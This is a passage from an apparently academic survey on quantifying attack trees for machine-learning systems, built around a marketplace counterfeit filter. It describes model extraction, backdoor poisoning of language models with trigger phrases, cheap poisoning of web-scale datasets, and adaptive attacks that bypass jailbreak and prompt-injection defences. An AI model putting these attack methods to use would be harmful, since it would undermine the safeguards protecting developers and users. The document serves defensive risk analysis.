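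*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) says that a measured harm rate can change even when the model doesn't, because it also depends on the procedure for provoking the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the way of sampling. A published percentage without these details is therefore incomplete as a leaf value, and the reader usually can't recover them later. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the records of earlier ones lacked the necessary detail.

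### Extraction needs a threshold

A copy can do the task well without agreeing closely with the original, because close agreement also requires repeating the original's mistakes. Maloyan defines the similarity of a stolen language model to its original as the share of test inputs on which the two answers match or have nearly the same meaning. Applying that definition requires another judge to decide which answers are close enough in meaning.

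Suppose a filter that labels photos "genuine" or "fake" is right on 95% of them. A copy that is always right would agree with the filter on 95% of photos but make none of its mistakes. That copy would suit a rival who wants a good filter. The counterfeiter is interested in the filter's mistakes, and a high agreement figure doesn't show whether the copy reproduces them. The most direct test of the counterfeiter's route is to prepare fake photos using the copy and count how many the original labels "genuine".

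Once the analyst has chosen a threshold, repeating the extraction gives a probability. Suppose the marketplace builds twenty copies of its filter, each from 100,000 queries, with these invented results:

| Agreement with the filter | Copies | Average pass rate of photos prepared on them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 12 | 0.30 |
| 89% to 90% | 5 | 0.10 |
| below 89% | 3 | near 0 |

With a threshold of 90%, the leaf for building the copy gets 12/20 = 0.6, and the route gets 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. With a threshold of 89%, the leaf rises to 17/20 = 0.85, but the average pass rate over those 17 copies is 0.24, so the route gets 0.85 × 0.24, or about 0.2. Changing the threshold therefore has little effect on the route, even though it changes the leaf a great deal, as long as the leaf value and the pass rate come from the same copies. An analyst who combined the 0.85 with a pass rate of 0.30 from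 another study would get 0.26, which is not a valid estimate for either experiment.

Published costs also depend on the goal. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. This layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Because there are far fewer internal numbers than fragments, the scores follow a pattern from which an attacker can work out how many internal numbers the model uses and, up to a mathematical transformation, the layer itself. The paper estimates that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model, would cost less than $2,000.

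A leaf labelled "learn the size of the model's internal layer" could have had a probability near 1 and a cost of $20 at the time. The experiment provides no probability or cost for a leaf labelled "obtain a working copy", because the team recovered only one layer of the model. A catalogue could label both leaves "model extraction".

Two developers have reported attempts to obtain a working copy of a model through their services. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of such copying and suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three rival developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would have to be strict to stop such a campaign. These figures help an analyst estimate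 an attacker's budget, but they don't show how close the copies came to the original.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Researchers used to state the requirement for poisoning a language model as a share of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more training data, up to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

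Souly and colleagues scored the attack by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they planted a backdoor in the fine-tuning data, the smaller set used to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

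On a leaf, the attack's probability of success is close to a step function, with almost no chance at 100 documents and almost certain success at 250. If the attack worked on all 24 models trained with 250 documents, the Wilson interval would start at about 0.86, so an analyst could enter a value between 0.86 and 1. This range applies to a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model something as complex as secretly sending out data.

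The remaining uncertainty lies before and after the training run. Before it, the attacker has to get the documents into the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated the cost of this step for image collections that are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone who trains on such a collection downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the domain names have expired, so an attacker can buy them and put other images there. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of the images in each of ten collections, and 0.79% of the most exposed one.

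For text, they describe a different method, which exploits Wikipedia's predictable schedule for publishing copies of all its articles. An attacker can edit a page minutes before it is copied, too late for moderators to undo the change in time. According to Souly and colleagues, earlier work by Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of a typical collection of training text in this way. That is more than a thousand times the share that the 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data.

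The 2023 prices no longer hold for six of the ten image collections, which have since adopted integrity checks that compare each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. An analyst who wants to use these prices must also check that the attacker controls the same things in both experiments. Carlini and colleagues note that existing attacks on such collections often need only 0.01% of the data, which is the share that $60 would buy. But the experiment behind that number let the attacker change captions as well as images, and the buyer of a domain name controls only the images. A SAND node that combined the $60 cost with that experiment's success rate would describe an attacker whom neither study tested.

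After the poisoning, developers train the model further, and the backdoor has to survive:

| Experiment | Poisoned data | What counts as success | After further clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | gibberish after the trigger | no test with realistic safety training |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) | 2% of the examples that teach refusal | a harmful answer after the trigger | the backdoor stopped working |
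| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) | 0.1% of the training data | the attacker's command, in at least one of 32 tries | the backdoor survived with one design and was much weaker with another |

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning 2% of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal, or 90 examples, made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. A later round of clean training on pairs of better and worse answers deactivated the backdoor, so the leaf for the finished model should be much lower than 0.9. Which result applies to a given system depends on when the attacker plants the backdoor, what the poisoned examples look like and what training follows.

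The rates in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also need conversion, because they measure whether at least one of 32 tries succeeds. A rate of 0.5 would mean about 0.02 per try if all prompts were alike. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data for the largest model of Souly and colleagues would take 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as in the 250 documents. The two studies therefore don't give a single answer to how much data a lasting backdoor needs.

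An attacker can also use a backdoor that someone else planted. Maloyan analysed a contest in which participants searched a model with 1.4 billion parameters for hidden triggers. They found strings that set off the unwanted behaviour about 99% of the time, but recovered only about 17% of the original triggers, barely above the baseline of 14%. The 99% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can see the model's parameters and wants to use somebody else's backdoor, while the 17% figure applies to a defender who wants to find and remove the planted triggers.

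### Evasion outside the digital test

For image attacks, the analyst can match the limit on the size of the change to the attacker's needs, such as how much noise a buyer would tolerate in a product photo. Text attacks often have no such limit. Maloyan excludes prompt injection and jailbreaks from his proof because an attacker who may add whole paragraphs isn't making a small change. A success rate for a text attack therefore needs a different boundary, such as a maximum length or number of queries.

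Physical tests add the conditions under which a camera sees the object. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier misread the sign in all the images they took under laboratory conditions and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. An analyst can't put 0.848 on a leaf labelled "the car misses the stop sign", because a car doesn't decide from one random frame. If the misread frames are spread evenly over the approach and the car follows the majority, it will almost always miss the sign. If the correct frames come last, when the car is close, it may still stop. An experiment to estimate the leaf value would count the approaches in which the car misses the sign, instead of the misread frames.

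How a published transfer rate should be used depends on its denominator, which may be all the inputs the attacker prepared or only those that worked on the first model. Maloyan reports that up to 62.6% of attacks on language models that grade other models' answers transferred from one openly available model to another. Suppose an attack works on the attacker's own model in 70% of cases. If the transfer rate counts only those cases, the chance that an input works on the target is 0.7 × 0.626 ≈ 0.44. If it counts all inputs, the chance is 0.626.

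The highest reported rate is also weak evidence about an unknown target, because the marketplace's filter may resemble the attacker's model less than two openly available language models resemble each other. The operator can measure transfer to its own filter, but an outsider who fills in the tree from the literature has to use the range of published rates for several pairs of models.

### The success rate as the probability of exploitation

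Maloyan goes furthest towards using the attack success rate directly. He defines the risk of an attack type as a sum over the vulnerabilities that it can exploit:

Risk = Σ (probability of exploitation × damage)

He suggests using the attack success rate from his experiments to fill in the probability. In a second version, the risk is the attack's probability of success times the severity of the result, and the success rate is again the estimate of that probability.

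A published success rate can serve directly as a leaf's probability only if the attacker already has access, makes one attempt, chooses inputs similar to the test inputs, and uses the same attack as the tester. A rate of 0.3 then means the attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, apart from sampling error. Under other conditions, the rate needs correction.

Maloyan mostly tests with the setting that makes a model give its most likely answer every time. Each input then always gives the same result, so the success rate is the share of inputs that work and doesn't measure the effect of repeated tries. Many deployed models add some randomness. In experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues on Llama 2, the success rate of one try stayed near 0.2 for most settings, while success within 49 tries rose as the answers became more random. More requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one,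 which hardly changes the average but matters to an attacker who keeps trying. Maloyan also gives a version of his formula for random answers and warns that the two versions need not agree.

His highest success rate, 73.8% against one small grading model, comes from an evolutionary attack, which repeatedly alters and rephrases candidate inputs and keeps the better ones. A leaf with the value 0.738 should therefore include the number of candidates tried, since an attacker who can submit only three inputs won't reach that rate.

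Summing over vulnerabilities can count the same success twice. Suppose prompt injection succeeds in 60% of tests, and the analyst lists two weaknesses behind it, poor input filtering and a model that obeys instructions in documents. Entering 0.6 for both gives 1.2, which isn't a probability. An OR node that treats the two weaknesses as independent would give 0.84. The correct value is 0.6, because the tests measured the attack and not the individual weaknesses. Maloyan notes that the sum needs rescaling, but rescaling wouldn't show that the two entries describe the same event.

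He also concedes that estimating the probability of exploitation is complex and often takes specialised tests, competition data, expert judgement or incident statistics. This concession makes the proposal close to an ordinary attack tree. The success rate goes on the final step, as the chance that the attack works once the attacker is in a position to try it, and other evidence is needed to estimate the chance of reaching that position.

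### Laboratory attackers and real ones

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the attackers assumed in research papers with conditions in companies. The researchers surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and asked who could access the training data, the model and its outputs. All six kinds of attack studied, including poisoning, evasion and model stealing, were possible in at least some settings. But research tends to assume that attackers control more training data and send more queries than companies usually allow.

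They also found that companies generally either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or give them no access at all. An analyst building a tree for one company can therefore look up which applies. A probability of 0.05 on the leaf "get access to the model" may describe an average over many companies, but for most individual companies the value is closer to 0 or 1. This supports the earlier objection to Yamaguchi and Aoki's assumed access probabilities.

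The survey and the newer results on language models differ on how practical attacks are. Grosse and colleagues consider the shares of poisoned data in many papers impractical, but Souly and colleagues needed to poison almost none of the data. Anthropic's report describes attackers with millions of queries, which few companies in the survey would have allowed. Much of the difference comes from the kind of system. Both attacks are possible against a developer that trains on the public web and sells answers to anyone, but an attacker would have to break in to use either one against a factory that trains a small model on its own sensor data. Analysts should therefore look for published attacks on systems with the same kind of access as their own. Kiribuchi and colleagues provide a table that sorts the attack literature by type of data, type of model and the attacker's capabilities.

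Real attackers sometimes have no reason to use a published attack. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that academic attacks may fail in real situations. They think ordinary cyberattacks are often more practical for someone who already has access to an AI system's computers. They base this on earlier studies and their own experience, and give no success rates of their own. In one of their examples, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the public repository Hugging Face in early 2024. Loading one could run the attacker's code. This kind of attack needs no poisoned documents or queries, and its chance of success depends on whether someone downloads the file and how the software opens it.

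The tree can include both routes, but researchers publish precise rates for mathematical attacks and few rates for ordinary ones. If the analyst leaves out the steps without numbers, the tree will overstate the importance of whatever researchers found easiest to measure.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The direct test is to fill in a tree from published results, write down its predictions, and then have a separate team attack the live system with the same budget and a real goal. For the marketplace, the goal would be to get a listing for a particular counterfeit accepted, and the team would have an ordinary seller account, $500 and a month. The team would record every attempt so that an analyst could calculate the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of success within a given number of attempts, and the share of handbags that never passed.

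One campaign is weak evidence about whether a tree's predictions are right, but a manageable number can test them against a clearly different prediction. Suppose the tree's estimate of a campaign's chance of success is 0.6, while a sceptic who expects published rates to shrink in practice predicts 0.3. Each success favours the tree by 2 to 1 (0.6 / 0.3), and each failure favours the sceptic by 7 to 4 (0.7 / 0.4). After about 16 independent campaigns, the evidence would typically favour whichever prediction is right by about 20 to 1. The campaigns must be on different systems, because 16 attempts on one filter would mainly measure that filter.

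This method does not work for attacks that rarely succeed. Kaur calculates how far a test without a single success should change an analyst's mind. Suppose an attack works either once in 100 tries or once in 200, and both rates seem equally likely beforehand. After 520 failures, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are instead once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the same 520 failures lower it only to about 44%. For leaves with such small values, an analyst cannot use published tests or a few dozen live campaigns to tell apart two estimates that differ by a factor of two.

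For larger values, the records from each step would show where the published numbers are wrong. If the copies of the filter are as good as the literature predicts but fewer photos transfer than predicted, the analyst corrects the transfer leaf and keeps the leaf for copying the filter. If both leaves are accurate but the campaign fails because the marketplace closes the accounts after thirty photos, the tree is missing a step.

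## How to model defences that attackers adapt to

Analysts disagree about what a defence node does to the attack it counters. They may model it as removing a step, multiplying the step's probability by a fixed factor, raising the step's price, or starting a new move in a game. These models can give very different results for the same defence.

Suppose the marketplace closes an account after ten blocked photos and checks new sellers more strictly, so that an account costs $30. On route A, where the seller posts altered photos to the live filter, each photo costs $2 and has a 0.05 chance of passing. Without the limit, a hundred photos cost $200 and succeed with probability 0.994 if the tries are independent. With the limit, one account allows ten tries, which succeed with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. A seller who buys ten accounts again succeeds with probability 0.994 but pays $500.

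| What the limit does in the tree | Value for a campaign of up to 100 photos | When the value is right |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the step | 0 | never, since even one account gives 0.40 |
| Multiplies the probability by 0.40 | 0.40 | the seller can't get a second account |
| Raises the price | 0.994 for $500 | the seller can buy accounts freely |
| Starts a new move | depends on what each side does next | the seller weighs each purchase, and the marketplace reacts |

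The factor of 0.40 applies to only one campaign size. For ten photos it would be 1, because the limit never takes effect. The factor also depends on how likely each handbag is to pass. If half of them can never pass and the rest pass with probability 0.1 per photo, the limit lowers the chance from 0.50 to 0.33, a factor of about 0.65.

The higher price fits an ordinary attack-defense tree, in which the attacker can counter a countermeasure:

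```
ATTACK   Post altered photos until one passes       $40
  └─ DEFENCE   Close accounts after ten blocked photos
       └─ ATTACK   Buy accounts                     $75
```

The seller needs an average of 20 photos, which cost $40, and about 2.5 accounts, which cost $75, so one accepted handbag costs about $115. The same limit adds far more to the cost of training the copy model. If the seller needs 100,000 answers from the filter to train it, at ten answers per account, they need 10,000 accounts, which cost $300,000. One defence can therefore need a different value on each leaf it protects.

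In a game, the seller decides after each closed account whether to buy another. Suppose an accepted handbag earns the seller $200. A new account has a 0.40 chance of success, so its expected return is $80. It costs $30 plus about $16 for photos, so the seller keeps buying. Now suppose the marketplace also tries to recognise returning sellers and stops 70% of their new accounts before the first photo. Another account then has an expected return of $24 and an expected cost of about $35, so the seller stops after the first account, and the campaign succeeds with probability 0.40. At $200 per handbag, a check that misses 30% of returning sellers' accounts therefore has the same effect as a perfect one. If a handbag earned $2,000, the seller would continue.

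### When the defender chooses first

According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, the defence trees of Bistarelli and colleagues were an early attempt to include the defender, and they allowed countermeasures only on leaves. Their analysis compared the attacker's return on an attack with the defender's return on a security investment, and a later version used game theory.

In the attack-defense trees of Copae and colleagues, the defender first chooses a set of defences. The attacker sees the choice and answers with the cheapest attack that still works. Repeating this for every budget gives the Pareto front. For the marketplace, with invented defence costs and the simplification that every attack eventually works at its listed price, the result is:

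| Defences | Cost to the marketplace | Seller's cheapest answer | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | altered photos, $40 | yes |
| Screen user reports | $5,000 | altered photos, $40 | no |
| Account limit | $10,000 | altered photos, $115 | yes |
| A person checks every handbag listing | $60,000 | bribe, $5,000 | yes |

The marketplace should buy report screening only together with defences that close the cheaper routes, because on its own it blocks a route that the seller wouldn't take anyway.

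The analyst can calculate the front from the bottom up by keeping a list of pairs of defender and attacker costs at each node. At an attacker's OR node, the analyst combines every pair from one child with every pair from the other, adds the defender's costs, takes the smaller attack cost and deletes the pairs that another pair beats. At an AND node, the analyst adds both costs. This method overcounts the cost of a defence that protects several branches. The person who checks listings closes the first three routes at once, but the method would count three such people, at $180,000. For graphs with shared nodes, Copae and colleagues use binary decision diagrams instead. They report that both methods can handle several hundred nodes.

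A Pareto front of costs alone does not show probabilities. In *Pareto Efficient Solution of Attack-Defence Trees*, Aslanyan and Nielson assign probabilities and costs to the attacker's and defender's actions, and warn that optimising probability and cost separately can lead to worse choices than considering them together.

If the budget is fixed, the analyst can also use integer programming, a standard technique for making yes-or-no choices under constraints. Kordy and Widel (2017), in *How well can I secure my system?*, extract every attack strategy from an attack-defense tree, together with the sets of defences that stop it. They then use an integer program to select which defences to buy. The program can minimise the number of strategies that remain open, minimise the worst damage from an open strategy, or maximise the cost of the cheapest open strategy.

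In their example, Eve wants Bob's Windows password. She can guess it, or steal the file of scrambled passwords from his computer and recover the password from that file. Bob has 50 minutes to learn about defences. Choosing a password that resists this recovery takes 60 minutes, disk encryption with a password takes 20, encryption with a key file takes 30, and training against eavesdropping takes 25. The program picks encryption with a password plus the training, which together stop all four variants of the file theft. If the training took 45 minutes, the program would pick both kinds of encryption, which stop three of the four variants.

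But Eve needs only one open strategy. In the second case she can also eavesdrop on the encryption password and steal the key file. In both cases she can still guess, because the tree has no defence against guessing. Counting open strategies suits a defender facing many attackers with fixed habits, but against one attacker who adapts, it is better to maximise the cost of the cheapest open strategy. This also answers Copae and colleagues' question for a single budget.

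The running time of Kordy and Widel's tool depended more on a tree's shape than on its size. It solved a random tree with 500 nodes in less than a second, took more than 20 minutes for one with 28 nodes, and had not finished one with 100 nodes after an hour. Kordy and Widel assume that every action succeeds and leave probabilities for future work. So neither their method nor Copae and colleagues' method can directly represent a defence that works 70% of the time.

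### Defences that work some of the time

The simplest way to represent a partial defence is a factor. Muller, Harpes and Muller (2017), in *Fast and Optimal Countermeasure Selection for Attack Defence Trees*, give each defence an effectiveness e between 0 and 1. If p is the attack's probability without the defence, the node gets

(1 − e) × p

If independent defences protect against the same attack, their factors multiply. A defence can have a different effectiveness for each attack, which suits the account limit. But attackers can't attack the defences in this version, so it can't represent the seller buying more accounts.

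Muller and colleagues choose the set of defences with the highest return, which is the damage times the fall in the root's probability, minus the cost of the defences. They applied the method to Luxembourg's standardised school exams, where an attacker might link results to individual students. A brainstorming session produced 81 attack nodes. They kept 16 security controls and estimated 58 effectiveness values, again by brainstorming. Their program took 0.36 seconds to find its answer, while an earlier tool that tried every combination took 54 seconds.

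The program is fast because it takes a shortcut that can miss the best answer. It abandons a combination as soon as one of its defences doesn't pay for itself when all undecided defences are left out. Muller and colleagues argue that such a defence can't become profitable later, since further defences only lower the probability at the root. This holds at an AND node but can fail at an OR node. Suppose an attacker has two routes, each with a 0.9 chance of success, the damage is $100,000, and closing either route costs $20,000. Closing one route lowers the probability at the root from 0.99 to 0.90, which saves only $9,000 in expected damage. Closing both lowers it to 0, which saves $99,000 for $40,000. The program would reject each defence on its own and never consider the pair. This matters most for attackers who adapt, because closing one route is worth little while they can switch to another.

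A defence can also have several steps, each of which may fail. According to the 2023 survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity*, attack-countermeasure trees have separate nodes for detecting an attack and for mitigating it. If the marketplace recognises 70% of returning sellers and staff close 80% of those accounts in time, the defence works 56% of the time. In the example above, the seller stops buying accounts if the defence works more than about 53% of the time, so a small drop in either rate could make buying accounts worthwhile again.

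Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker (2016), in *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios*, model attacks in which both sides make moves and defences may fail. They translate an attack-defense tree into a stochastic game, in which chance also affects what happens after each move. The tree divides the attack into phases. In each phase the defender acts first, and the attacker sees which defences the defender is trying but not whether they will work. Both sides learn which phases succeeded before they choose their next actions.

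In one example, an attacker wants to infect a computer. Sending the virus by email works with probability 0.2 and handing out a USB stick with probability 0.6, so using both gives 0.68. The anti-virus program works with probability 0.7. Running the file works with probability 0.75, and the defender can undo the infection with probability 0.85. The attacker's best chance against the best defence is

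0.68 × 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.15 ≈ 0.023

An ordinary bottom-up calculation would give the same probability, because both sides do best by trying everything. But the attacker's expected cost is different in the game. The email and the stick cost 100 units together, and running the file costs 50. An attacker who runs the file only if the anti-virus program has failed spends about 110 on average, while one who commits to every step in advance spends 150. This difference can decide whether the attack happens if the attacker stops when the costs exceed the gain.

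Aslanyan and colleagues also analysed a break-in at a warehouse with fences, cameras and guards. The game had 1,072 states, and the attacker's highest probability of success was 0.41. Their trees include a node for an alternative that the attacker tries only after the previous one has failed, which can represent buying a second account. But in their model every action succeeds or fails independently, so the results would still be wrong for a filter that always recognises a particular handbag.

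### Attackers who switch routes

In these phases, the attacker chooses a set of actions and waits for the results, but a real attacker may retry a step, switch to another route and come back later. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models this on graphs made by joining steps in sequence or in parallel. Each step has a chance of success that never rises after a failure, and the attacker is locked out after a set number of tries. The defender distributes a fixed amount of delay over the steps. An attack that reaches the goal after time T is worth exp(−λT), so a slower success is worth less. The delay can also represent the risk of detection on each try.

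The number of possible plans grows exponentially, but Tan and colleagues prove that the attacker needs only a simple rule. Each available step gets a score, called an index, and the attacker always tries the step with the highest index. The indices are quick to compute, which lets the defender search for the best distribution of delay.

One of their examples shows why a step shared by several routes should be modelled only once. An attacker can take a slow, certain route that lasts 2.5 time units, or spend one unit on a step that opens twenty quick attempts, each of which takes 0.1 units and works with probability 0.1. With λ = 1, the slow route is worth exp(−2.5) = 0.082, and the best plan, which starts with the shared step, is worth 0.177. If the analyst draws twenty separate routes, each with its own copy of the shared step, the slow route looks best. The analyst would then defend the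 wrong route and underestimate the value of the attack by more than half. The copy model in the marketplace tree is a shared step of this kind.

Ten attempts per account fit this model directly, with each account as a separate branch, but an attack that learns from its failures, such as SimBA, does not.

Planning for an attacker who can switch routes may also change which defences a team chooses. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) compares defences on an attack graph with 33 nodes and 57 connections, in which no single node lies on every route. The game-theoretic defence limited the attacker's success to 0.09, compared with 0.275 under a simpler rule based on the shortest path. The best nodes to protect were those shared by several routes. These results come from a model, so they show how much worse the simpler rule performs if attackers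 behave as the model assumes.

| Method | Can a defence work only some of the time? | How the attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Copae and colleagues | no | picks the cheapest attack after seeing all defences |
| Kordy and Widel | no | uses any strategy left open, including attacks on defences |
| Muller and colleagues | yes, through a factor | can't attack a defence |
| Aslanyan and colleagues | yes, with a stated probability | chooses again after each phase |
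| Tan and colleagues | yes, through delay and lockout | chooses again after each try |

### When the attack itself changes

The methods of Muller, Aslanyan, Tan and their colleagues need probabilities of success as inputs. Copae and colleagues, like Kordy and Widel, instead assume that a step works unless a defence blocks it. Attackers can also adapt by changing the attack to suit the defence, and then the old probabilities, or the assumption that the defence blocks the step, may no longer hold. Suppose a defence is tested against an attack that predates it and lowers the success rate from 0.60 to 0.06, a factor of 0.1. If attackers redesign the attack and reach 0.45, the factor becomes 0.75. If the leaf still holds 0.06, no rule for combining the nodes can correct that error.

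Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested published defences against adversarial examples using attacks designed for each defence, and many of the defences lost most of their reported effect. The original tests had usually used existing attacks that were not designed for the defence. Adversarial training was the best-known defence to keep much of its effect, though it made one query attack more successful in Yamaguchi and Aoki's experiment.

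The same has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. An attack-defense tree should assume the order in the paper's title, in which the developer publishes or deploys a defence and the attacker then has as much time as needed to study it. Testing a defence against attacks that predate it tends to overstate its effectiveness.

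If the only available test of a defence used an old attack, an analyst can still use the result as the optimistic end of a range. The defence may reduce the success rate by as much as the test shows, or it may do nothing. In the example, the leaf would get a range from 0.06 to 0.60. If the choice between two defences changes within that range, the team needs an adaptive test before it decides. Each stronger attack in such a test narrows the range by raising the lowest plausible success rate.

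An adaptive test also needs an assumption about the attacker's resources. An attacker can redesign an attack once and then use it on many systems. The modeller may reasonably assume that an attacker targeting a single small shop uses published tools, but should assume that someone will redesign the attack if thousands of shops share the same filter.

### Defences with a proven limit

Some defences, such as certified robustness against evasion, come with a mathematical proof that limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A certificate for one photo proves that no change up to a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. Suppose the marketplace's filter recognises and certifies 70% of the counterfeit photos in a test. An attacker who alters counterfeit photos within the stated size can then succeed on at most 30% of them, with any method and any number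 of tries. For a hundred alterations of one photo, the probability at the leaf on route A would fall from 0.994 to at most 0.30, apart from sampling error in the test.

One common method is randomised smoothing. The filter classifies many copies of the photo, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most frequent answer would win a share p of all noisy copies, the answer can't change as long as the alteration is smaller than

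R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values. Because the tester estimates p from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester sets in advance.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32 if each colour value runs from 0 to 1. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. Moving each of them by 8 steps out of 255, the common limit in experiments, makes an alteration of size 12, which is far larger than R. An analyst who entered 0.30 for an attacker with that much freedom would be relying on a valid proof that doesn't cover the attack.

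The certificate also covers only one photo, and the seller can photograph the handbag again. If each new photo independently has a 0.3 chance of lacking a certificate, the chance that at least one of ten photos lacks one is 0.97, which would raise the limit on the leaf from 0.30 to 0.97. To keep the lower limit, the marketplace would have to control how the seller takes photos.

Differential privacy gives a similar limit for poisoning. Developers use it to protect people whose data a model learns from. The training procedure adds noise so that any single record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of exp(ε), where a smaller ε means stronger protection. If q is the chance that a filter trained on honest data accepts the counterfeit, then with k false reports that chance is at most

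exp(k × ε) × q

With q = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, a hundred false reports can raise the chance to at most 0.027, and three hundred to at most 0.20. At five hundred, the formula gives 1.48, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. In the marketplace tree, the retrained filter accepted the handbags with probability 0.4 once the reports got through. With a hundred reports, that probability would fall to at most 0.027, and the probability of the whole route would fall from 0.2 to about 0.013.

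Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents. With q = 0.01, the formula limits an attacker with that many records only if ε is below about 0.018, and the noise needed for so small an ε usually makes a model much less accurate. Many practical versions of differential privacy also allow a small extra probability of failure, which grows with the number of poisoned records.

A measured attack success rate is a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve, while a proven limit is an upper one and may be far above what any real attacker achieves. An analyst can put both on the leaf and calculate the root once with each. If every attack step can only help the attacker and the analyst combines the steps correctly, upper limits on the leaves give an upper limit at the root. A proven limit on the altered photos does not limit the attacker's chance of succeeding through the bribe.

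### Evidence that would settle the choice

The marketplace could test the account limit by paying people to beat it. Each tester would get one handbag, $200 for expenses and full knowledge of the limit, and a comparison group would work without the limit. The $200 pays for four accounts with ten photos each, which gives a success probability of 0.87 if the tries are independent. Among 30 testers, modelling the limit as a higher price predicts about 26 successes, as a fixed factor of 0.40 predicts 12, and as removing the step predicts none. The comparison group would show whether some handbags can never pass.

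The marketplace would test whether the tree needs a game by switching on the check for returning sellers and varying the reward testers earn for an accepted handbag. Testers who earn $200 are expected to stop after one account, while those who earn $2,000 are expected to continue. If both groups buy the same number of accounts, the analyst can leave out the game and give the leaf a fixed price. If the testers with the higher reward buy more accounts, a single value on the leaf can't describe both kinds of seller.

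The test should also give testers time to change the attack. The marketplace would measure the pass rate per photo in the first week and again after a month, when testers have studied the filter. If the rate stays near 0.05, the analyst can keep the old measurement for the leaf. If it rises to 0.20, one account succeeds with probability 0.89 instead of 0.40, and the limit needs a new value however the analyst draws it.

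## Whether trees help people judge security better

Even if the marketplace can't estimate any of its leaf values to within a factor of two, drawing the tree might still help its staff by reminding them of the bribe or showing a manager why a better filter won't keep every counterfeit out. Researchers have tested on students and practitioners whether attack trees help in such ways. None of the experiments described here involved a machine-learning system, so they are evidence about the diagrams in general.

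### Finding threats and missing them

Opdahl and Sindre (2009) compared attack trees with misuse cases, which add attackers' actions to the diagrams that software engineers draw of users' actions. According to *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025), the 63 students in this supervised study were more effective with attack trees but rated the two methods about equally.

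*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplaces. Attack trees again tended to help people find more threats, but misuse cases led them to threats from earlier stages of development, so Karpati and colleagues recommend using both. The advantage of trees may be small, since *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports that the difference was not statistically significant in one of the two comparisons, apparently the one with practitioners.

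A count of the threats people find doesn't show how many they missed. Schiele and Gadyatskaya's review of earlier work includes a more direct test of completeness. It involved LINDDUN, a privacy method that comes with a catalogue of ready-made threat trees. LINDDUN users identified relevant threats but overlooked many others, so a catalogue of trees doesn't guarantee a complete analysis. Students who used the STRIDE checklist also overlooked many threats.

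### Reading a tree and building one

Lallie and two colleagues at the University of Warwick tested how well 63 people could recall, understand and apply attack graphs and fault trees, the engineering diagrams from which attack trees descend. Participants did better with attack graphs, and those with a computer-science background did better with both kinds of diagram. Schiele and Gadyatskaya suspect that vocabulary caused the gap between people with and without that background, because two of the fault trees had labels such as "sshd_bof(1,2)".

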